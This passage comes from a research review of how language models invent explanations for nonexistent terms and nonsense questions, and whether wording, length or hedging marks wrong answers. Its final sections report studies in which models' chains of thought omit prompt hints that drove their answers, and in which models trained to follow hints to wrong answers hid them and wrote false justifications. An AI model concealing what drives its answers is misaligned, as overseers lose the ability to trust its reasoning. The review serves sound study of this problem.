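| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 48% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 5% | 62% |
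| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9% | 67% | 15% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 33% | 22% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 29% | 29% |

The most striking gap is Gemini 2.5 Pro's on terms. It confirmed that 2.8% of them existed when asked directly, but explained 35.0% when asked what they meant. Both questions covered the same 1,060 terms, so the model explained at least 32% of them despite declining to confirm that they existed. It could evidently judge these terms correctly, but did not do so when the question presupposed that they existed. Users who doubt a term can therefore ask whether it exists before asking what it means, but this precaution isn't reliable, because the same model did equally badly on both questions about entities.

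Jung and Gonen also asked questions about nonexistent terms that were closer to a request for a mechanistic rationale, such as why people chose the name or what problem X was designed to solve. Models fabricated more in response to these than to questions about dates and places. Jung and Gonen suggest that a date or a place has to take a definite form, while many more replies can pass as an origin or a use. If so, models invent explanations more readily than bare facts because explanations are easier to make up. But a few of the etymology questions have true answers. One asks about the term's Greek or Latin root, and "entermolecule" does contain a Greek root, the word for intestine. A reply that gave the root correctly could still count as fabricated.

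Reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer, did badly when asked what invented terms meant, even though they seldom said directly that an invented term was real. Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models fabricate more, in line with earlier results from AbstentionBench, a broader test of unanswerable questions. Their own evidence is indirect, because they compared different models rather than one model with its reasoning on and off.

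More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS 20B. Its rate of fabricated meanings for terms fell from 55% at the low reasoning setting to 41% at the medium one. But at the medium setting the model often reached the length limit before it gave an answer. It finished 80% of its replies about the meanings of terms and only 25% of those about places, and the rates leave out the unfinished replies. If the model hit the limit mostly on terms whose meanings it would have invented, the improvement may not be real.

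Larger models weren't consistently better. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate of fabricated meanings of terms fell from 23% at 1.7 billion parameters to 8% at 14 billion, then rose to 14% at 32 billion. In the Llama 3 family, it rose from 26% at 8 billion parameters to 51% at 70 billion. Specialist training had mixed effects. On invented medical terms, MedGemma 4B fabricated 47% of its answers, compared with 90% for the general model of the same size. On invented legal terms, the specialist model SaulLM 7B fabricated 90%, compared with 64% for its general counterpart.

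A reply that abstains may still contain inventions. Jung and Gonen found false claims about related things in 11 of the 64 such replies they read. Mistral 7B, for instance, called the Delta crash "not a widely known aviation incident" but then described a collision of a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport and gave a date for it.

Web search often helps. Jung and Gonen noticed that the consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, which search before they answer, abstain in many of these cases, probably because the search finds no match. They did not measure how often. They expect search to help less with rare real terms, which return a few matches, and with languages other than English. Some hospitals and government agencies also can't let a model search the web. Even a model with access to a search engine can invent an explanation, as happened with the badger saying.

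### Nonsense made from real words

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench uses real terms in questions that make no sense, unlike PhantomBench, which uses invented terms in ordinary questions. One BullshitBench question, which AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"* reproduces, is how much of the variation in a company's quarterly profit comes from the font weight of its invoices and how much from the colours of its financial dashboards. The causal link to profit is invented, so a model that goes along with the question has to make up a mechanism.

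The second version has 100 questions, 40 on software and 15 each on finance, law, medicine and physics. Gostev's project page (petergpt, *BullshitBench v2*) mentions 13 techniques for writing them, such as "misapplied mechanism" and "plausible nonexistent framework". Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade every reply, giving it 2 points if it clearly rejects the premise, 1 if it raises a problem but still works with the premise, and 0 if it treats the nonsense as valid. The final score is the average of the three grades.

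Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, reported results for 88 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Models clearly rejected between 2% of the questions (GPT-4o-mini) and 91% (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Claude models took the top 11 places. The best model from another company was Qwen 3.5 with 78%, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both reached 48%. In May 2026 Gostev added GPT-5.5 chat, which clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27.

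Progress has been uneven. According to Arena, OpenAI's models improved from 12% with GPT-4o to 48% with GPT-5.4. Google's rose from 15% to 48%, then fell to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 43%, and its successors scored much higher. Size explains some of the variation, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, scored only 13%. Arena infers that developers can train models to reject nonsense. The steep rise among Claude models fits that inference, though nobody outside Anthropic knows which change in training produced it.

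Several families of models rejected fewer questions with reasoning switched on. Arena tentatively suggests that reasoning training rewards models for solving whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to build an answer rather than to check whether the question deserves one. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique that shares the benchmark's name, covers 25 comparisons of the same model at different reasoning levels. Reasoning raised the score in 8 of them, lowered it in 11 and made no clear difference in 6. It mostly helped Claude, Qwen and Grok, and mostly hurt the models from OpenAI, Google and Moonshot.

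Orbis describes two replies by Gemini 3 Pro to one of the legal questions. Without reasoning, the model opened by stating that there was "zero attributable elasticity", and got full marks. With reasoning, it called the question magnificent and used cognitive fluency theory, signalling theory and the psychology of litigation to build a plausible explanation for something that does not exist. The theories themselves are real. All three judges gave the second reply zero.

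Orbis's main criticism is that the benchmark rewards a style of refusal as well as the detection of nonsense. The instructions to the judges give zero to a reply that recognises the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers anyway. Of 3,242 replies with the lowest grade, 194, or 6%, contained explicit signs that the model had noticed, such as the words "not a real concept". Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, observed that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term, then defined it and devised a way to score it. (Orbis counted these signs with a text search, so the 6% is approximate.)

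The length of replies may also explain part of the reasoning result. Judges have to decide whether the answer in a reply outweighs the objection, which is harder when the reply is long. Reasoning made Claude's replies slightly shorter and the other models' replies longer, and replies that grew tended to lose points (the correlation between change in length and change in score was −0.38). This doesn't show that length itself lowered the scores, because a model that answers instead of objecting will naturally write more.

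Accepting the criticism would hardly change the order of the companies. If the 194 replies moved up to the middle grade, the average for OpenAI's models would rise from 0.769 to 0.782, Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364, and DeepSeek's by about 0.06. The judges are another source of doubt, since they disagreed on about 30% of replies, and the GPT judge scored OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher than the other two judges did.

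Orbis also concedes that grading replies by what the user takes away is defensible, and this seems the right choice for invented explanations. A user who receives a scoring system for fiduciary intensity has been given a fabricated rationale, even if the reply began by calling the term non-standard. The criticism matters more to readers who want to know what the model recognised, because the benchmark's charts use the label "detection rate", which is misleading for that purpose.

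### One false detail in a medical case

A false detail is much harder to spot in a realistic setting than in a question about font weight, which looks odd to most readers. For *Multi-model assurance analysis*, by Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), doctors designed 300 short descriptions of patients, each with one invented element. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a sign called "cardiac spiral sign".

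The researchers counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82% across six models and several prompting methods. Models elaborated slightly more often on short cases than on long ones. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, made no significant difference, so random variation in wording is probably not the main cause.

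A one-line caution in the prompt worked better. It reduced the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o, the best of the six, improved from 53% to 23%. This fits the results from PhantomBench, since a case description presents its details as established and the caution makes them seem less certain. However, models still fabricated often with the caution, and it would be less useful if it also made them treat genuine findings as doubtful. That is a real possibility, since the models that abstained most often in PhantomBench also tended to abstain more on common, real concepts.

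Newer models may not be safer here. Respan, a software vendor, reports that a follow-up in *npj Digital Medicine* found a rate of 65% for GPT-5 on the same test, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

Allaf and Ozcan asked how much harm such answers could do. They put 100 orthodontic questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, without web search. Forty-five of the questions contained something invented, such as a bracket system that no one makes. By their broadest definition, 449 of the 500 replies contained a hallucination. Only 65 replies, or 13% of the 500, contained one that could change a patient's treatment, such as a detailed account of a non-existent clinical protocol. Most of the others had references that the researchers couldn't verify, which the broad definition counted as hallucinations even though some may exist. Allaf and Ozcan chose how to separate harmful from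 harmless errors themselves, after their main analysis, so the 13% depends on their judgement. Still, the result suggests that an overall hallucination rate is a poor measure of danger.

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classifies the design of Omar and colleagues as unlike real use because it depends on intentional misrepresentation. Allaf and Ozcan likewise call their benchmark a stress test and warn against reading its rates as the frequency of errors in ordinary use. Real notes do contain misheard names and copying mistakes. However, a model can often correct a typing error because it usually resembles the right word, while an invented term such as "serum neurostatin" has no correct version.

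### When making sense of nonsense is the right response

People who hear an odd phrase usually try to find a meaning for it, and conversation would be difficult if they didn't. A model that does the same may be showing competence, so some of the "fabrications" in these tests may be good interpretations.

In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) had two small models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, describe situations in which odd or impossible sentences would make sense. They used 200 sentences from five research collections. People rated each sentence from 1 (nonsensical) to 7, with and without these contexts. The average rose from about 3.9 to 5.3 with Phi's contexts and to 5.4 with Llama's. Both raters gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" the lowest rating without a context, but it was rated 6 after Llama described flashes of lightning that made the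 figures in a portrait appear to run. Neither model could make sense of some sentences, such as "The posterity conducts the origin".

The ratings are noisy because only two people judged each sentence-context pair, and their agreement was weak. It would be unreasonable to call the lightning a fabrication, because the prompt asked for a situation and the models supplied one without presenting it as a real event.

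In 24 of the 400 contexts, the model defended the sentence as an established expression in some field, the same mistake as in the badger reply. For instance, Llama or Phi explained "Small bush wins no more" as a colloquialism from poker. Olsen and Padó point out that the models present such usages as facts, and that many, including this one, appear nowhere online.

The objection therefore holds against only some ways of scoring. Interpreting an odd phrase is competent if the reply presents the interpretation as a guess or an imagined case, but it becomes fabrication if the reply reports a usage, origin or effect that doesn't exist. PhantomBench's scoring mostly follows this distinction, since a reply that breaks a term into parts and says what they could imply counts as abstaining. BullshitBench is harsher on interpretation. A reply about the invoices might sensibly suggest that hard-to-read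 invoices delay payment, but it would lose marks unless it also made clear that nobody can divide up profit by font weight. Charitable interpretation is harder to defend in the medical cases, because a doctor who reads about the "cardiac spiral sign" needs to know whether it is a recognised finding.

### Explanations of real things

These tests support one version of the claim that invented explanations are common. When asked, many models supply meanings, origins and uses for things that don't exist, and they do so more often when the question is worded as if the thing were real. But many of the questions were requests for an explanation, including the searches ending in "meaning", so the tests don't show how often models add explanations nobody asked for.

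These tests also can't show that invented explanations differ from true ones, because an invented premise has no true explanation to compare with. Allaf and Ozcan included 55 questions that contained nothing invented, but their categories for fabricated devices and protocols apply only to the other 45.

PhantomBench comes closer to a comparison because Jung and Gonen also asked models about real concepts, both common ones and rare ones that appear at most 15 times in the Dolma corpus. Models treated rare concepts much like invented ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and data set, abstention rates for rare and invented concepts correlated at 0.76, compared with 0.32 for common and invented concepts. Most models abstained more often on invented concepts than on common ones, so they explained the common ones more often.

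On that evidence, a term is slightly more likely to be real if the model explains it. Suppose one in ten of the terms a user looks up is invented, and the model explains 35% of the invented terms, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and 95% of the real ones. Out of 1,000 terms, it explains 35 invented and 855 real ones. An explained term then has a 4% chance of being invented, down from 10% before the model replied.

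The 95% is an assumption, and an explanation of a real term can still be false. Jung and Gonen recorded whether the models answered questions about real concepts but did not check whether the answers were right, so their figures for rare concepts may include many explanations as wrong as the one for the Delta crash.

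## Comparisons of the wording of right and wrong answers

Comparisons of right and wrong answers can show whether a rationale is a sign that the answer is wrong, which tests with invented premises cannot. Several research groups have compared the wording of right and wrong text, but most measured features that are easier to measure than explanation, such as length, resemblance to a story, or the frequency of words like "might".

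### Story-likeness

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) asked in *Confabulation* whether hallucinated text reads more like a story than true text does. They trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a text is a story, using Reddit posts that experts had marked as stories or not. They then used this probability to score replies from three collections of conversations in which hallucinated replies are labelled.

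| Collection | Who wrote the hallucinated replies | Mean score, hallucinated | Mean score, true | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.65 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 | 0.64 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 | 0.53 |

(The AUROC values follow from the published means and standard deviations if the scores are roughly normally distributed.)

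The gap is smallest in HaluEval, the collection that most resembles what a chatbot user sees. There the score is barely better than guessing at separating true replies from hallucinated ones. Among the most story-like replies, the order reverses and the true ones score slightly higher, with an upper quartile of 0.768 compared with 0.759 for the hallucinated ones.

The larger gap in FaithDial comes from replies that people wrote. Crowd workers labelled 21,445 of these replies and rewrote them to remove whatever the source material didn't support. Sui and colleagues found the hallucinated originals more story-like than the rewritten versions, but removing unsupported content from a chat often means removing a personal anecdote, so the difference may only reflect what the workers cut. The 0.518 in the table is the average for 2,852 original replies without a hallucination label, but these include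 replies that the workers had labelled "generic" or "uncooperative". A reply like "That sounds nice" gets a low story score whether or not it is accurate.

Sui and colleagues also fitted a regression to 43,842 replies, counting partly hallucinated replies as hallucinated. The association between story score and hallucination is weak, with the predicted chance of hallucination rising from 59% at the lowest possible score to 73% at the highest. It is highly significant, but almost any association would be with so much data.

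Even a large gap would not settle the question about rationales, because the output of a classifier trained on Reddit posts doesn't show whether it detected a story or a causal explanation. "Ice floats because it is less dense than water" is a mechanistic rationale but not a story, and "My grandmother kept bees when I was small" starts a story without explaining anything. The two overlap in accounts of origins, such as the experiment that supposedly gave peanut butter platform heels their name.

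### Length

Wrong answers are often longer than right ones, as they should be if they contain more explanation. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports tests of hallucination detectors on two small models' answers to about 11,600 factual questions. The models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, saw five examples of very short answers before responding, and GPT-4o mini judged whether each response was correct. Wrong answers tended to be longer, and the length of a single answer gave an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues that checks whether repeated answers agree in meaning, reached 0.77 and 0.73, but it needs ten extra answers to every question.

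Older results for length look even better, but they are misleading. Many researchers have graded answers with ROUGE, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer. If the reference is "1813", a full sentence correctly stating that *Pride and Prejudice* came out in 1813 can fail because of its extra words. Under this grading, length gives an AUROC of 0.87 for the same Mistral answers, mostly because ROUGE gives longer answers lower scores.

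Refusals may also distort the result. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a hallucination, and a refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than an answer such as "Paris". If refusals produced the result, length should identify hallucinations best where models refused most often.

| Model and question set | Refusals as a share of "wrong" answers | AUROC of length |
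|---|---|---|
| Llama, SQuAD | 27% | 0.69 |
| Llama, NQ-Open | 27% | 0.69 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 8% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 7% | 0.69 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 5% | 0.66 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 1% | 0.73 |

Wrong answers are longer even without refusals. Length predicted errors best for Mistral on TriviaQA, where the model refused only 11 of 3,842 questions. Refusals may well raise some of the other figures. The shares are calculated from the published refusal counts and accuracies.

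*The Illusion of Progress* suggests that the extra words appear because models add context to keep a false answer coherent, and because one mistake leads to more. This would fit the idea that models support their errors with reasons, but the paper doesn't analyze what the longer answers contained.

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, compared concise and verbose responses from 14 models. They told the models to answer as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could. They used only questions whose correct answer is one to three tokens long, and counted any longer response as verbose. They scored responses by recall, the share of the words in the correct answer that also appear in the response, which if anything favours long responses. Concise responses still scored about 12 points higher on average, and higher in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and question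 set.

Zhang and colleagues then read verbose responses that were not fully correct and sorted them into five types. The model repeated the question, listed several candidates ("Pig, donkey, rabbit" for a question about costumes whose answer was "bunny costumes"), was vague ("It is very large" for the size of a dataset), used needless formatting, or added detail. Only added detail resembles explanation, and their example is a response that gives a sprinter's time as well as the sprinter's name. The mix of types varied greatly. Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly repeated the question on one set and mostly listed candidates on another, while detail was the most common type for Llama 3 70B on a set about research papers, at 33%. Since Zhang and colleagues sorted no correct responses, it is unclear from their figures whether added detail is more common in errors.

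They did find that models were less certain when they gave longer responses, and they suggest why. When a model is sure of "16.5", that token is clearly the most likely first token. When it isn't sure, many tokens are about equally likely, and the model may begin with a safe one, such as the first word of the question. It then needs more words to finish the sentence. On this account, uncertainty makes the response longer, and the extra words needn't explain anything.

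Length can also reflect difficulty, since hard questions may lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) describes a selection effect in which hard questions are over-represented among long chains of thought.

The results for chains of thought fit this explanation fairly well. *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) analyses the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks. On Omni-MATH, whose mathematics problems range from basic arithmetic to olympiad level, both models got about 70% right, and accuracy fell by 6.2 percentage points (DeepSeek) or 3 points (Claude) for every additional 1,000 words of reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, where both got about 9% right, length did not predict accuracy. If nearly every question is too hard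 for a model, the length of its reasoning can no longer be used to tell which questions are too hard.

### Causal words

The closest to a direct test of the signature claim comes from education research. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro label what teachers were doing in transcripts of mathematics lessons, such as restating a student's answer or pressing a student for reasons. They asked for a concise explanation of each label and collected 30,300 labels with rationales. They compared the labels with those of trained educators, then counted several kinds of words in the rationales using LIWC, a standard word-counting program for psychological research.

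Causal words such as "because" and "therefore" were more common in rationales for right labels than in those for wrong ones (0.18 vs. 0.12 per 100 words, *p* = 0.015). This is the opposite of what we would expect if invented causes revealed errors. Rationales for wrong labels contained more hedges and more words like "think" and "realize", and they were longer for most kinds of label. Words of contrast, such as "but" and "however", were about equally common in both.

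The difference in causal words is much too small to help anyone judge a single answer. Right rationales contain about one causal word per 560 words, compared with about one per 830 in wrong rationales. A typical rationale in this study is one sentence long, so a reader would go through dozens of them before finding a causal word such as "because".

It may also come from the labels rather than the quality of the reasoning. When a teacher really is pressing for reasons, the transcript tends to contain "why" or "how do you know", and an accurate description of it will use the same words. Ahtisham and colleagues list "because" and "justify" among the words that mark a correct label of this type.

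Word counts also don't separate a model's own doubt from doubt that is part of what it describes. In the paper's example of a rationale for a wrong label, Gemini describes a teacher clarifying that a measurement "might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". Here "might" expresses doubt about the volume as part of the teacher's explanation, and Gemini states its own view of what the teacher is doing without hedging. Ahtisham and colleagues nevertheless read the word as a sign of the model's uncertainty. The sentence also contains "because", although the label is wrong.

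More fundamentally, the prompt asked for a rationale every time, so the study can't show whether models volunteer reasons more often when they are wrong. Testing that would require matched right and wrong answers to questions that don't ask for an explanation. Raters who don't know which answers are right would then mark whether each one names a cause. No such study has come to light, so the central comparison behind the signature claim seems to be missing. The results for stories, length and word counts are indirect substitutes for it.

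### Hedging

Even if excessive explanation doesn't reliably mark an answer as wrong, unsure wording might. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested this with five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, and registered their hypotheses before scoring any answers. They used 142 factual questions, each in a complete version ("Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?") and a version without the detail needed to answer it ("Of which tribe was this chief?"). Nobody asked the models how sure they were. Two raters marked whether each answer contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

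Most answers had no hedge, including 75.3% of the wrong ones and 88.9% of the right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% compared with 40%), but hedges were too rare to identify most errors. Hedging predicted errors only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56.

The "unhedged" answers also include some with words such as "likely" and "generally", because Sadi and colleagues used three levels and grouped these words with plain statements in the middle one. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers were emphatic, with words like "definitely". Most confident errors in this study are confident only in the sense that the model stated them plainly, as people state most facts. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged hedges.

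When a question was incomplete, the models asked for the missing detail about a third of the time and otherwise guessed what the question was about. Their error rate rose from 39% on complete questions to 52% on incomplete ones, but their wrong answers were not clearly more likely to contain a hedge. Hedges appeared in 27% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The models mentioned the missing context or said what they had assumed in only 6% of the answers they attempted.

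Chains of thought contain more open signs of doubt. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues measured the models' accuracy when particular words appeared in their reasoning. On Omni-MATH, DeepSeek-R1 was right 72.5% of the time overall but only about 30% of the time when its reasoning contained "guess". Claude's accuracy fell less, from 69% to about 55%. "Stuck" and "hard" were also associated with lower accuracy. General hedging was much less informative, as the correlation between the share of hedged sentences and accuracy ranged from −0.24 to −0.04.

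A rule that marks an answer wrong if its reasoning contains any of the five worst words predicted errors better than the confidence percentages the models gave when asked. The rule's correlation with actual errors was 0.31 on Omni-MATH and 0.22 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with less than 0.1 on both for a cut-off on stated confidence. These figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy somewhat, because Vanhoyweghen and colleagues chose the words for their consistency across the same two benchmarks. Some words on their longer list, such as "positions", "four" and "combination", have little to do with doubt. They may be on the list because they are common in counting problems, and both models did worst in discrete mathematics. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues similarly explain that "therefore" goes with right answers because the models did better on mathematics than on most other subjects.

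Doubt voiced in a chain of thought may show that the particular attempt is going wrong, or only that the question is hard. Comparing repeated attempts at the same question can separate the two. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) first used GPT-4o to label 15,282 pieces of reasoning by 15 small models. Text-only models were right 14 percentage points less often when they voiced uncertainty than when they didn't. The study then had the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempt each of 250 mathematics problems eight times. Across attempts at the same problem, the reasoning version was about equally accurate with and without voiced doubt (a difference of 0.6 points), but the ordinary version was still 9 points less accurate when it voiced doubt.

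For the reasoning model, voiced doubt seems to have been only a sign of a hard problem. This result comes from one small model on one type of question, and GPT-4o had the correct answers while it labelled, which may have biased its labels. This risk is clear for another label, which marked confidence that suited the strength of the reasoning. Text-only models were right 99.6% of the time when they received it. Still, the result is a reason for caution about every comparison in this area that doesn't hold the question constant, including those based on length.

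Words such as "wait" and "but" are even less reliable. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that in three reasoning models, these words are among the most common markers of reconsideration both before and after the model settles on its answer.

### Confidence after reasoning

A wrong answer can also be confident in the sense that the model gives it a high probability. Psychologists have found that people become surer of a claim after explaining it, and some models show a similar effect.

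Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models more than 15,000 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test with 57 subjects. Each model answered once with only a letter and once after reasoning step by step. Fu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter. Reasoning improved accuracy overall and raised the confidence of all seven models. Confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. In subjects such as history and moral disputes, reasoning hardly improved accuracy and often reduced it, but the models still became much more confident in their wrong answers.

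This may partly be a ceiling effect, because the models already gave their right answers higher probabilities, which had less room to rise. A second comparison avoids this problem by including only questions on which a model chose the same letter both times. The model's accuracy on these questions is the same both times, so any change in calibration must come from confidence. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that are right (0 is perfect), rose for all seven models in this comparison. It rose from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study. Across all the questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were better calibrated with reasoning, because their accuracy rose too.

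Fu and colleagues attribute the rise to the way models generate text. Each new token depends on everything before it, including the model's own reasoning. If the reasoning has just concluded that the average speed is 72 km/h, and 72 km/h is option B, then the letter B is almost certain to follow, whether or not the calculation was right. In symbols, with *r* for a possible chain of reasoning,

P(B given the question) = Σ P(*r* given the question) × P(B given the question and *r*),

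where the sum runs over all the chains that the model might write. The probability Fu and colleagues measured after reasoning is the last factor, for the one chain that the model happened to write. Suppose half of a model's chains argue for B and half for C, and each ends with 99% on the letter it argued for. Every single run then looks 99% confident, although the model picks B only half the time. A reader who sees one run can't tell this from real certainty.

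The measured probability still has some value. In one of the paper's examples, a coherent but mistaken chain of reasoning led to a wrong answer letter with 94% probability, noticeably lower than the 99% or more that followed correct reasoning.

Results are better for models trained specifically to reason. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six of them with similar models without this training on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons, and their calibration improved as their reasoning went on. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to habits such as backtracking and trying alternative approaches. A model that argues for only one option has no reason to become less sure. These results don't contradict those of Fu and colleagues, who tested models without such training, told them to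 think in at least three steps, and measured the probability of an answer's letter rather than the confidence a model expresses.

Newer models still have this problem on some tasks. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 state their confidence before and after solving problems. The later estimate was often better. But on logic problems, Claude's calibration error rose from 0.34 to 0.47 after it worked out an answer, and the AUROC of its confidence fell from 0.77 to 0.70. The lower AUROC means that its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well, which a uniform rise in confidence would not have caused. The changes were smaller on trivia questions.

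The evidence that more reasoning brings more overconfidence is weaker. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that long reasoning locks a model into its first guess. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 47 trick questions with four limits on reasoning length. But calibration error fell as reasoning increased, from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy. They also report that confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 percentage points at every limit. That is impossible with a calibration error of 0.015, because calibration error is never smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy.

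Training can change how confidence responds to reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method for training models to estimate their confidence both before and after they reason. On every set of questions tested, the change in confidence after reasoning was more positive for right answers than for wrong ones. Fu and colleagues found the reverse in models without such training.

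## Experiments that change the cause of an answer and read the reasons given

An experimenter can test whether a rationale is faithful by supplying a cause for the answer, as Nisbett and Wilson did with the position of the stockings. Comparing the wording of right and wrong answers can't test this, because nobody knows what produced each answer. For a language model, the cause might be a hint in the prompt, the order in which a question names two things, or the model's tendency to answer before reasoning. If changing the cause changes the answer, but the stated reasons never mention it, they leave out part of what produced the answer.

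Models are convenient subjects for such experiments because a researcher can ask one the same question a thousand times, with and without a hint, and earlier attempts don't affect later ones. But a cause that the rationale leaves out can lead to a right answer as well as a wrong one, so an unfaithful rationale doesn't necessarily mean the answer is wrong.

### Answering first and explaining afterwards

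In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues studied what happens when a model commits to an answer too early. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no". ChatGPT got 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 only 17%.

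The models gave a reason for every wrong answer. GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime, saying that it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9685. In a new conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. It also named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked separately, it said he had gone to Bowdoin. In these separate checks, ChatGPT rejected 67% of the false claims in its explanations, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, because one mistake leads a model to make others that it would otherwise avoid.

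Their explanation starts with the limited computation that a model can do for each token. Testing whether a large number is prime probably takes more steps than this limit allows, so the first word of the reply is sometimes a bad guess. Once "No" is part of the text, the model continues with something that fits it. A factorisation usually follows a denial that a number is prime, so the model writes one to support the answer it has already given. This helps to explain why models attach reasons to their guesses, which the incentive to guess does not explain. People often say yes or no before explaining, and models learn to write in the same order.

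The recognition figures may be too high. All the claims in the separate checks were false, so "no" was always the correct reply. A model that tends to answer "no" would therefore seem to recognise its own mistakes. The experiment also doesn't show that rationales are more common in wrong answers.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed all the errors about senators. Errors fell to at most 10% for prime numbers and 30% for flights, but about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim. A mistake early in the reasoning can lead to further false claims, just as answering too soon can. In one case, ChatGPT stated that three flights left a city when there were only two, then invented the third.

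### Biased prompts and shortened reasoning

Even when a model writes its reasoning first, the reasoning may not determine its answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested this by giving models prompts with an added feature that favoured a particular answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives two examples of such features, a pattern in the position of the correct answers and a suggestion from a supposed expert. The features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (nostalgebraist, 2024) explains that this result rules out the simple account in which the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning alone leads to the answer.

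Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the reasoning instead of the prompt. They cut chains of thought off after each sentence and recorded the model's answer at that point. If the model already gives its final answer after two of six sentences, the last four probably had no effect on it. They also inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly from task to task.

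Lanham and colleagues point out that post-hoc reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful. Someone who sees at once that 48 is even can still truthfully cite its last digit. Conversely, a model may need its reasoning to reach an answer and still give a misleading account of how it got there.

Another weakness of the truncation test is that it probably measures, in part, how hard the questions are for each model. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* notes that in Lanham and colleagues' tests, a model with 13 billion parameters appeared more faithful than both smaller and larger ones. This is probably because the smallest models couldn't make good use of reasoning and the largest often didn't need it.

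### Hints and the models that follow them

Developers have since trained models to write long chains of thought before they answer, and many researchers treat this text as an account of how a model works. Barez and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, estimate that about a quarter of recent papers that use chains of thought present them as a way to interpret the model. Among medical AI papers, 16 of 42 did so.

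Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of these models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, or a block of data about the question that includes the answer. They then looked at cases where the hint changed the answer, and counted the chain of thought as faithful if it acknowledged the hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

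Unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving the hints out to save space. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings that rewarded them for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time, and wrote justifications for the wrong answers instead.

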